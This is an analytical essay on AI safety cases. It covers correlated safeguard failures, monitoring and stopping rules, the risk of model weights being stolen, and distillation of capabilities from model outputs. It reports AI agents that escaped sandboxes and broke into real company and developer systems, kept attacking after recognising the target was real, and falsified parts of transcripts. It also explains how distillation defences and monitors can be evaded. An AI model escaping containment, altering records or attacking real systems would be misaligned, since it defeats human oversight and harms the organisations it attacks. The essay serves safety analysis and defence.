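Suppose two layers, A and B, each fail in 1% of attempts. If the failures are independent, B still fails only 1% of the time when A has failed, so both fail in 0.01% of attempts, or 100 breaches per million. If everything that defeats A also defeats B, the second layer adds nothing and both fail in 1% of attempts, or 10,000 breaches per million.

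Even if only a tenth of each layer's failures come from a single fault that defeats both layers, and the other failures are independent, both layers fail in about 0.11% of cases. That is about 11 times the rate calculated by assuming that all failures are independent.

OpenAI's package service was a shared point of failure. Keeping agents apart and keeping them off the internet both depended on it, though they looked like separate protections. Detection was also at risk, because on July 19 agents that had broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

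The protections in Anthropic's tests also depended on one another. The misunderstanding that left the internet connected also made the prompt false. The prompt said there was no internet access, which was partly why Claude treated real systems as part of a simulation. This made the model's training less likely to stop it from attacking a real company after the sandbox failed. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real in all four of its runs, and continued anyway. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but convinced itself that it wasn't. Only the newest model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real, and it had already broken in by then.

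Large groups of agents create another dependence. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a 0.1% chance of finding a way out of its sandbox, the chance that at least one would succeed is:

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 70%

If that agent can tell the others how it got out, the remaining sandboxes may offer little protection. METR found that the agents together reached milestones that they could not have reached alone, partly because some sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the group.

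OpenAI now recommends overlapping and independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting attacks. Complete independence is unrealistic when the same company builds every layer, often with the same software and staff. A developer should therefore measure how well the second layer works after the first has failed. OpenAI later did this with a model that reviews agents' riskier actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments on records of the attack, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. The agents did not face this reviewer during the attack, so it might do worse against agents trying to evade it.

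### Monitoring and the rule for stopping

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has a month to repair its safeguards after learning that the risk is approaching the limit. At Hugging Face, the agents went from running code on one part of the system to having administrator access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. For a deployment like the one at Hugging Face, the rule has to take effect within hours, and staff should stop the work before they investigate.

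On June 27, OpenAI let the test continue while the cause of the alert was still active. The most severe alerts reach staff at any hour, and under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like.

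Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a faster check the company has introduced, a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks such actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic is also setting up a process to verify that a sandbox is sealed, which would have directly addressed the false premise in its own tests.

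Under these rules, a company that received 20 severe alerts a week and could not dismiss two of them within half an hour would have to pause some work twice a week. Managers would be under pressure to raise the threshold for an alert, and if they raised it, the safety argument would need revising.

The monitoring also has to use records that the agents cannot alter. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly tightened containment after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with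 the models' capabilities.

A developer also needs a rule for restarting. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests two days after finding the July compromise. It had repaired the known flaws, but its incident-response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether training reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes would reliably address its causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so a company might reasonably restart low-risk work before it ends.

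The Fable suspension raised the question of how serious a failure has to be before a safety argument lapses. In a statement quoted in Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*, Anthropic objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases by frontier developers if the same standard applied across the industry. Anthropic has since proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they add beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how easily someone can turn them into an attack and how easy they are to find. Under a graded rule, a narrow bypass might require a new classifier within days, while a universal one might require immediate suspension. A developer should agree on these responses with regulators before release, because afterwards the developer has a strong interest in calling every failure minor.

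### Poor execution or a flaw in the approach?

Some security specialists regard these incidents as ordinary mistakes. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) blamed preventable weaknesses in the test environments. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that the security company Armadin had an agent try to break out of a test, and then learned to add guardrails and clear rules of engagement. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures. On this view, deployment-specific arguments are sound, and companies only need to check the arguments' premises more carefully.

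The objection is partly right. Anthropic could have found the open connection by testing for it, and OpenAI could have stopped its evaluation on June 27. Reasoning can also be valid even if it depends on a false premise.

But competent execution is one of the premises, and a developer has to estimate how likely it is. Four leading developers had containment failures within months of one another, which is evidence that such failures are not very rare. The premise also has to hold continuously. If containment has a 99% chance of holding in any week, and the weeks are independent, its chance of holding for a year is 0.99⁵², or about 59%.

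Better execution would not have removed every cause, either. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown vulnerabilities, which no ordinary checklist would have included. OpenAI also found that its models had sometimes been rewarded in training for probing systems outside their tasks, and that this probing became more common during one of the training runs used to produce the research model. A correctly configured sandbox would contain such a model but would not change its tendency to try to get out.

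A weights-level claim that a model lacks the relevant skills would have held despite all of these failures, but nobody could have made that claim about these models, because they had those skills. Their developers could only choose not to run them or rely on conditions that might fail. A developer that relies on such conditions should also limit the harm if they fail, for example by running fewer agents at once, giving them no shared services and removing tasks that no model can solve.

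## How much rests on keeping the weights secure?

The safeguards around a deployed model affect only people who reach it through the developer. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other computers, where no classifier screens the requests, nobody checks the account and the developer cannot withdraw the model. The thief can also undo the refusal training with a little fine-tuning. One theft therefore defeats all of these protections at once, even if they were otherwise independent.

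### The arithmetic of a theft

Let p be the probability that someone steals the weights during the period that the safety argument covers. Let R₁ be the risk while the model stays in its deployment, and R₂ the risk once the weights are out. The total risk is:

R = (1 − p) × R₁ + p × R₂

Suppose that the hypothetical model M has a cyber risk of 0.1% while contained and 5% once it has escaped, and that p is 10%. Then:

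R = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.09% + 0.5% = 0.59%

About 85% of this risk comes from theft. Halving the contained risk with better classifiers would reduce the total only to 0.545%, while halving the chance of theft would reduce it to 0.345%.

To keep the total at or below an accepted level τ, the developer needs:

p ≤ (τ − R₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

If τ is 0.3%, p can be at most about 4%. If R₁ and R₂ are both below τ, the total stays below τ for any value of p. M's developer is in this position in biology, where it can make a weights-level claim, but not in cyber.

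The chance that the weights have been stolen also grows over time. A 10% chance of theft each year amounts to 27% over three years, and the developer cannot get a stolen copy back.

### Five levels of attacker

A 2024 report by Sella Nevo and colleagues for RAND, a research organisation, sets out five security levels. Each level describes the attackers that a system should usually be able to stop.

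| Level | Attackers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, and experts who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups with other priorities |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal hacking groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber institutions in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies and many state-sponsored groups |
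| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A handful of operations by the strongest nations |

RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then estimated the minimum measures for each security level. For example, SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5 requires eight. Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another, since a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

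The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A developer who completes the list for SL4 therefore has weaker grounds for claiming that those measures would stop an intelligence agency than a developer at SL2 has for claiming that its measures would stop opportunistic hackers.

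RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. A model on an API has to be connected to the internet, and RAND did not think anyone could use standard methods to defend such a system against a determined and capable state. *Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that the SL5 Task Force has been developing prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies could adopt. It adds that security teams at AI companies want better protection but are trying not to slow development.

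### What Anthropic claims and what it leaves out

Anthropic describes its security mainly by the attackers it should stop. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that its ASL-3 protections, which it applies to its more capable models, should defend the weights against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals and corporate spies. It excludes from this claim state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with state-scale resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders.

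Anthropic's policy excludes sophisticated insiders, which it defines as anyone inside the company who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The policy is therefore narrower than SL3, which covers insiders, and it leaves out some of the people best placed to steal the weights. Before May 2025, it explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised (Anthropic, 2026).

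Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends stronger security for the whole industry once models can either replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons or automate the work of large research teams. Developers of such models would probably need security roughly in line with SL4. Anthropic does not commit to reaching that level alone, but it plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and to fund ambitious research into better security.

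Anthropic's reason is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may justify continuing, but it does not reduce p.

A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company's next risk report again excludes states and sophisticated insiders. According to the commentary, Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attackers. The August report lists ten security controls but withholds caveats about six of them, and it does not identify the six. Publishing the caveats could help a thief, but without them an outsider cannot judge how much protection the ten controls give.

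The outside assessments relevant to these claims are mostly opinions. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker added that nobody had stated this publicly.

*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them, and Anthropic offers Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. The critic believes that Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage by its hosts and probably could not. Anthropic's deputy head of information security added a note to the post, and the dispute was partly about whether a host's staff count as sophisticated insiders. The answer affects whether Anthropic kept its promise, but it doesn't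 change the risk. If a host's employees could copy the weights, they add to p whether or not the policy covers them.

In an outside test of a related system, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI use and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. Outsiders would learn more from an equally thorough test of weight security than from a list of controls.

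METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' policies, would require a company to meet SL3 before developing a model with dangerous skills in cyber, biology or AI research. A company that fully met SL3 could still lose the model's weights to an intelligence agency.

### How developers keep copies from leaving

The simplest defence is to keep fewer copies. RAND recommends holding them on a small number of closely monitored systems, because one forgotten, poorly protected backup can undo the security of all the others. Some of its experts also wanted to limit access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A partial solution is to give researchers software that lets them use the model but not copy the weights. At Anthropic, a second employee must approve any request for access to the weights.

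Confidential computing protects the weights while the model is running. Ordinary encryption protects a file while it is stored or sent between computers, but a processor normally has to decrypt the weights to use them. Someone who controls the machine could copy them then. With confidential computing, the decrypted weights exist only inside a protected part of the hardware, which would reduce the need to trust a cloud company's administrators. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for production use.

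A developer can also limit how much data leaves the building. M has one trillion parameters, so at one byte per parameter its weights take up 1 terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes. On an ordinary fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 13 minutes. With a limit of 10 gigabytes a day, copying them would take:

1,000 ÷ 10 = 100 days

Slowing the theft of the weights mainly helps by giving the developer more time to catch the thief. Suppose the theft would take 100 days and the developer had a 2% chance of noticing it each day, independent of the other days. The developer would then have an 87% chance of noticing within the 100 days. If the thief could compress the weights to half their size, the theft would take only 50 days, and the chance of detection would fall to 64%.

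Extra copies weaken this defence too. If ten data centres each held M under the same limit, a thief with access to all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and finish in ten days.

The limit also restricts legitimate use. Ten gigabytes a day is enough for about ten million answers of 1,000 characters each, but a popular service might need ten times as many. Some of RAND's experts thought the limit extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. They may have had different products in mind, since a small research service needs to send out far less data than a public chatbot.

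Anthropic already limits outgoing data, and claims only that this makes a large theft slower and easier to detect. The limit doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive, which is why RAND's higher security levels add guards and device inspections. It also doesn't stop someone from training another model on M's answers.

### Known leaks

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

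An incident at Anthropic in April 2026 shows that stolen access is much easier to deal with than stolen weights. According to the August commentary, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets software use a model. The key gave access to models including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody had accessed the weights. If the contractors had copied the weights, cancelling a key would not have ended their access.

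The thief could be an AI model, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face also read credentials stored in OpenAI's own systems. METR's template therefore calls for protection against a model that tries to copy itself.

The public record probably leaves out the most serious attempts. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND also notes that advanced intruders usually go undetected for years. A lack of public reports that a state has stolen a particular model is therefore weak evidence that no state has.

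### What a thief could do with limited computing power

A thief with little computing power could not use M on the same scale as its developer, so the risk after a theft depends partly on how much computation each kind of harm takes.

M would need at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold its weights. At $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $940 a day, which a criminal group could afford. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a leading model cost less than $0.005 per thousand tokens. At that rate, a thief could generate about two billion tokens for $10,000. A lone thief might pay more per token because large providers use their chips more efficiently, but the cost would still be tiny compared with the reported $78 million to train GPT-4. RAND concludes that misusing a model is fairly easy once someone has the weights.

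A few thousand well-chosen answers might be enough to plan one serious attack, and computing costs would hardly limit that. Computing power would matter more for harm that requires many copies of the model to run at once, such as attacks on thousands of companies.

A thief could also publish the weights, and then other people would supply the computers. Suppose the risk from M after a theft is 2% if the thief keeps the copy and 8% if the thief publishes it. If both are equally likely, the average is M's 5% risk after a theft. If limited computing power halved the 2% to 1%, the average would fall only to 4.5%.

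Someone who can steal M from well-protected servers probably has more money and skill than the average attacker, so a weights-level claim that assumes a small adversary budget B may not cover the most likely thieves.

Stealing a model's weights adds less risk if an equally capable model is already free to download. METR's template requires protection only for models at least as capable as some open-weight model. The blogger who reviewed Anthropic's August report thinks open models such as GLM-5.3 already match Claude Mythos 5. But in NIST's tests, another open model, Kimi K3, lagged far behind the strongest closed models at developing exploits, which is a reason for more caution.

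The advantage of a stolen model also shrinks over time. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. If that continued, someone could train a model as good as M with an eighth of the computation after two years. The methods are harder to protect than the weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can reveal one in conversation. Weight security may therefore only delay a rival with enough computers to train its own model, though it still keeps M from people who could not afford to train one.

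### Can anyone estimate p?

A developer cannot calculate p from past thefts, because there are too few known cases. If five developers had each gone three years without a known theft, those 15 developer-years would still give a 95% upper bound of 18% on the chance of theft per developer each year. If only half of all thefts were discovered, the upper bound would be 36%. Both figures assume that thieves will try no harder in future.

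Expert judgement does not give a precise answer either. RAND's experts scored how feasible each method of attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. Each score covers a single operation against a company with only basic security, and the operation counts as successful if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, so the scores are not estimates of p. p also depends on the number of attempts. If each serious attempt has an independent 2% chance of succeeding, p is 9.6% with five attempts a year and 33% with 20. A developer might estimate the chance per attempt by paying outside experts to try to steal a harmless file of the same size, but it would still have to guess the number of attempts.

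The uncertainty has a large effect on M's risk:

| Chance of theft, p | Total risk | Share of the risk from theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15% | 34% |
| 4% | 0.30% | 68% |
| 10% | 0.59% | 85% |
| 30% | 1.57% | 96% |

If informed people could reasonably put p anywhere from 1% to 30%, M's developer cannot show that the total risk is below 0.3%. The same range would be enough if the accepted level were 2%, because the total risk stays below 2% even when p is 30%. A rough estimate can therefore support a safety argument, but only if the conclusion holds at the pessimistic end of the range.

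The value of p may also rise over time. According to the August commentary, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent as it uses more data centres and attackers get more capable models. It also expects stricter customer checks and other safeguards to make stealing the weights relatively more attractive. If better classifiers halved M's contained risk but raised p from 10% to 11%, the total would be 0.594%, slightly higher than before.

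For attackers that a developer admits it cannot stop, the cautious approach is to assume that they will get the weights. Suppose that M's developer has good evidence that criminals have at most a 2% chance of stealing M, and that states are certain to get a copy but would add only 0.05% to the risk. The total would be roughly:

0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 5% + 0.05% ≈ 0.25%

That is within the 0.3% limit. The argument no longer needs an estimate of how likely a state is to steal M, but it does need evidence that a state would cause little extra harm with M and would keep its copy secure. Security tests cannot provide that evidence, and a state that already employs skilled hackers might still use M to attack many more targets.

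## How much capability leaves through a model's outputs?

A limit on outgoing data can make stealing a model's weights take months, but it does almost nothing to stop people from collecting the model's answers. Those answers can be used for distillation, in which a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The word originally meant training the student to match the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible output. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, people now mostly use it for the simpler process of collecting a stronger model's answers, usually through an API, and training a weaker model to predict them. Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and anyone with an account can try the same thing on somebody else's model.

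### What passes to the student

A student model learns from the teacher's answers, which don't contain most of the teacher's safeguards. The classifiers, account checks and monitoring stay with the provider, as they do when someone steals the weights. The teacher's refusals come from its weights, but the student would learn to refuse only from examples of refusals, which the person training it can delete. That person can also start with an open-weight model whose refusals somebody has already removed, and use the teacher's answers only to make it more capable.

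The text needed to transfer a capability can be small and cheap to obtain. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) used 9.7 million tokens, or roughly 40 megabytes, which would be less than half a percent of a 10-gigabyte daily limit on outgoing data. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) puts the price of a few thousand API queries at tens of dollars.

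### Dangerous skill from harmless answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether distillation can transfer a dangerous skill when the teacher refuses every dangerous request. They used eight chemical-weapons tasks that Anthropic had built classifiers to block. Their training data contained no help with these tasks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer about 5,000 harmless questions from a neighbouring field, after filtering out the substances most likely to be useful for a weapon. They then used the questions and answers to fine-tune open-weight models that never refuse.

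They measured the result as the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

gap recovered = (student after training − student before) / (teacher − student before)

The teacher's score came from a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which attempted the tasks instead of refusing. If the teacher scored 7 and the student went from 2 to 4 with training, the student would have recovered 40% of the gap. The open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B recovered 38.8%, and the smallest student, with 8 billion parameters, recovered 24.7%. Students trained on chemistry textbooks or their own answers instead of the teacher's improved little or got worse, so the gain came from the teacher's answers and not just from extra practice.

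The table shows how the result for Llama 3.3 70B depended on the teacher and the data. Every figure is a share of the gap to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Biology answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.9% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collected in the same way as the harmful ones below | 33.7% |
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, main experiment | 38.8% |
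| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.9% |
| Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus | 71.1% |

Safeguards that blocked the harmful answers would have reduced the gain by about a third, from 50.9% to 33.7%. But the student learned more from a newer teacher's harmless answers than from an older teacher's harmful ones. The student was still improving at 10,000 examples on some tasks but stopped improving after about 500 on others.

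These percentages depend on how well the researchers could grade the answers. Earlier work had used a rubric that counted technical keywords, and by that measure Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap. Kaunismaa and colleagues instead had an AI model compare each answer with reference answers, one part of the procedure at a time. When chemical weapons experts compared 120 pairs of answers, the new method agreed with them in 88% of cases, compared with 75% for the keyword rubric and 72% for choosing the longer answer.

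The new method also detected 50.9% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in good answers, compared with 10.5% for the rubric. But it still missed about half, and one mistake can make a whole procedure useless. The study is therefore strong evidence that the students' written answers improved, but weaker evidence about how much those answers would help someone in a laboratory.

Classifiers did not prevent the transfer. The researchers repeated the experiment with a demonstration system guarded by Anthropic's classifiers. The classifiers refused 99.92% of their harmless chemistry questions, so the researchers switched to everyday subjects and collected 4,035 usable answers. The student recovered 49.0% of the gap, compared with 47.2% when the teacher was unguarded. Anthropic's later classifiers flag far fewer legitimate requests, so collecting harmless answers would presumably be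 easier now.

The same formula shows when a student would become dangerous. The hypothetical model M scored 70 in cyber, against a danger threshold of 50. If the best open-weight model scored 20, a student that recovered 40% of the gap would reach 20 + 0.4 × 50 = 40. It would have to recover this much to reach the threshold:

(50 − 20) / (70 − 20) = 60%

If M's successor scored 100, recovering 37.5% would be enough. So a developer can make other people's models more dangerous by improving its own, even if its safeguards work as well as before.

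The 40% figure may not apply to cyber capabilities. When OpenAI's testers trained gpt-oss on a stronger model's successful solutions to hacking challenges, the gain was at most four points. Their small training sets may partly explain this, but tasks with many steps may also be harder to learn from written answers than a procedure that fits on a page.

### The campaigns of 2026

Commercial rivals appear to distil on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) describes over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three are Chinese developers, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. They reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts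 at once.

Some of the requests were for Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. Others were for it to grade answers, so that the grades could be used as rewards in training another model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Anthropic bases its attributions on internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies. The counts are Anthropic's own, and it has an interest in how people interpret them because it competes with these developers and cites the campaigns in support of export controls on advanced chips.

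In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused the same three developers, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They wrote in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction.

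Some details of the advisory are doubtful. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after the first release of R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models or confused the dates. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which anyone can download, so not every model on the lists was available only through an API.

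China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation baseless. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use. It accused Washington of a double standard because US developers have disclosed distilling Chinese models. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

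### How much of the rivals' progress does distillation explain?

The ministry argues partly that distillation is normal, which does not contradict the claim that it happened. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a US Senate committee there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. The larger disagreement is about how much the companies gained.

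The US agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. Anthropic makes the somewhat weaker claim that the companies' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on a frontier model's answers is a fast way to get a new model's reasoning started, but is far from the main reason for Chinese progress. On that view, Chinese developers would keep advancing if they lost access to those answers.

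The dispute sharpened in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop it. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who found that K3 called itself Claude in a notable share of its answers. This suggests distillation, but a model might also learn this from Claude's answers on public websites. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the accusation and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

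Sceptics also doubted that Moonshot had enough time. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) counts 15 days between July 1, which it treats as Fable's release date, and K3's preview. But July 1 was when Anthropic restored access, and Fable had also been available for about three days in June. About 18 days would be too short to build a model of K3's size from scratch, but could be enough to collect answers for the last stage of training. The objection is therefore a good argument against K3 being mostly a copy of Fable, though Moonshot could still have used some of Fable's answers.

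Nobody outside these companies can directly measure how much of a model's capability came from distillation. Request logs record what a company collected, but not how much its model improved as a result. To find out, the company would have to train the model twice, with and without the collected answers, and compare the scores. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* treats the share for K3 as unknown.

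A safety argument needs to establish whether a student could reach a dangerous score, which does not require knowing this share. A student could reach such a score even if distillation explained only a tenth of its overall progress. Distillation could also explain much of a student's progress without passing on the dangerous skill. If Moonshot did train K3 on Fable's answers, K3 apparently did not learn to write exploits as well as Fable does, since it lagged far behind the strongest closed models on NIST's tests of that skill. Fable's classifiers may have helped prevent this by blocking requests for exploits.

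### What the defences achieve

Providers can look for distillation in their traffic. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists the warning signs in the agencies' advisory, which include accounts that run around the clock, new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits, and groups of accounts that behave alike. These signs are suited to detecting campaigns with millions of requests. Even in campaigns of that size, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each by Anthropic's figures, so an analyst would have to look at many accounts together.

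A smaller attack would be much harder to notice. The main experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues needed about 5,000 answers, which is 0.03% of 16 million. At 700 exchanges per account, an attacker could collect them with eight accounts, asking only harmless questions. The detection of the commercial campaigns is therefore weak evidence that a provider would notice someone distilling a single dangerous skill.

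In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three automatic detectors on different ways of collecting answers. Two of the detectors recognised an attack that generated its questions from templates and follow-ups. But the detectors could hardly distinguish ordinary traffic from questions an attacker had taken from existing collections. Some published Chinese research is also about distilling models without being detected, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*.

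If a provider cannot recognise the distiller, it can make all its answers less useful for training. Jiang tested nine versions of this defence. A 14-billion-parameter teacher answered 10,000 questions, and a 7-billion-parameter student learned from the altered answers. The last column of the table shows how much the alteration reduced the teacher's maths score, since honest users also get the worse answers.

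| Change to the answers | Student's maths score | Student's coding score | Fall in the teacher's maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | None |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8% |
| Wrong answers to 30% of questions | 66.6% | 93.9% | 24% |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 13% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 84% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that had a large effect, and only in maths. Code may be harder to protect because a working program already shows how to solve the problem. Jiang tested one pair of related models, with an attacker who used every answer unchanged. A more careful attacker could check the answers and discard the wrong ones, so these defences would probably work even less well in practice.

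Removing the reasoning cut the teacher's maths score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This drop is surprisingly large, since deleting the working should not change an answer the model has already reached. A commercial provider can avoid much of this drop by keeping the model's reasoning hidden and showing users a summary of it. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both do this with some models.

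Hidden reasoning can still leak. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers extracted hidden reasoning from encrypted parts of a provider's responses. It also cites a method that reconstructs plausible reasoning from answers and short summaries, and recovers much of the benefit of training on the original reasoning. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported that the security company Xint had moved reasoning from one model to another by exploiting a flaw in how OpenAI condensed long conversations.

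Libon and colleagues explain why published results on these defences can mislead. They describe an attacker by its query budget (the number of requests it can make), its data budget (the number of different questions it has), and what the API allows it to do, such as write the first words of the model's answer. Most studies assume the attacker asks each question once and does nothing else.

Libon and colleagues retested a defence called antidistillation sampling, which steers the teacher towards words that should make a student trained on its answers worse. In the original tests, which used 5,231 maths questions, the defence reduced the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by 20%. Libon and colleagues recovered much of the student's loss just by deleting repeated passages from the answers before training. When they also doubled the query budget and asked again after wrong answers,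 the student recovered almost completely at the three weakest settings of the defence. When the API let them choose the first word of each answer, the student recovered almost completely with larger query budgets at every setting that kept the teacher reasonably accurate.

A provider should assume that an attacker will make at least as many requests as an honest user who keeps trying until the answer is right. If the defended teacher answers correctly with probability a on each independent attempt, and the attacker has D questions, this means a query budget of:

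Q = D / a

For 5,231 questions and a = 0.7, the budget is about 7,500 requests. The true average would be higher, because a model that fails a hard question once will often fail it again. Stronger defences lower the value of a, so honest users need more attempts and a provider has to allow them more requests. An attacker can also use this larger allowance.

More requests do not always produce a better student model. Liu and colleagues increased the number of requests from 100 to 10,000 for four distillation methods, and general test scores fell for two of them. Their student models already had general training and were learning a mixture of subjects. Someone who wants one narrow skill, as in the chemistry experiment, may gain more from extra data.

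Watermarks can help a provider detect whether another model was trained on its model's outputs. The provider hides a statistical pattern in its model's choice of words, and a student model trained on those words may inherit it. Chang and colleagues developed a test for this pattern that needs only the suspected student's answers. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the test detected 79% of distilled students when the pattern depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. The best earlier test detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively. They also report that Anthropic has watermarked text from Claude models released since August 2026.

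A watermark can help a provider prove that a student model was trained on its outputs, and the threat of proof may deter a company with a reputation to lose. But it cannot remove a student from circulation once somebody has published it. Further training on unmarked text can also weaken the watermark's signal in the student's answers. Liu and colleagues tested three older watermarking methods and found that the watermarks did not reliably survive training.

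The agencies also recommend that providers secretly alter their answers to confirmed distillers or switch suspected ones to a weaker model. This could interfere with safety testing, because an evaluator who sends thousands of similar questions may look like a distiller. An evaluator who was secretly given a weaker model would underestimate the real one. The agencies therefore advise providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators when the model changes.

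### Harm from combining models

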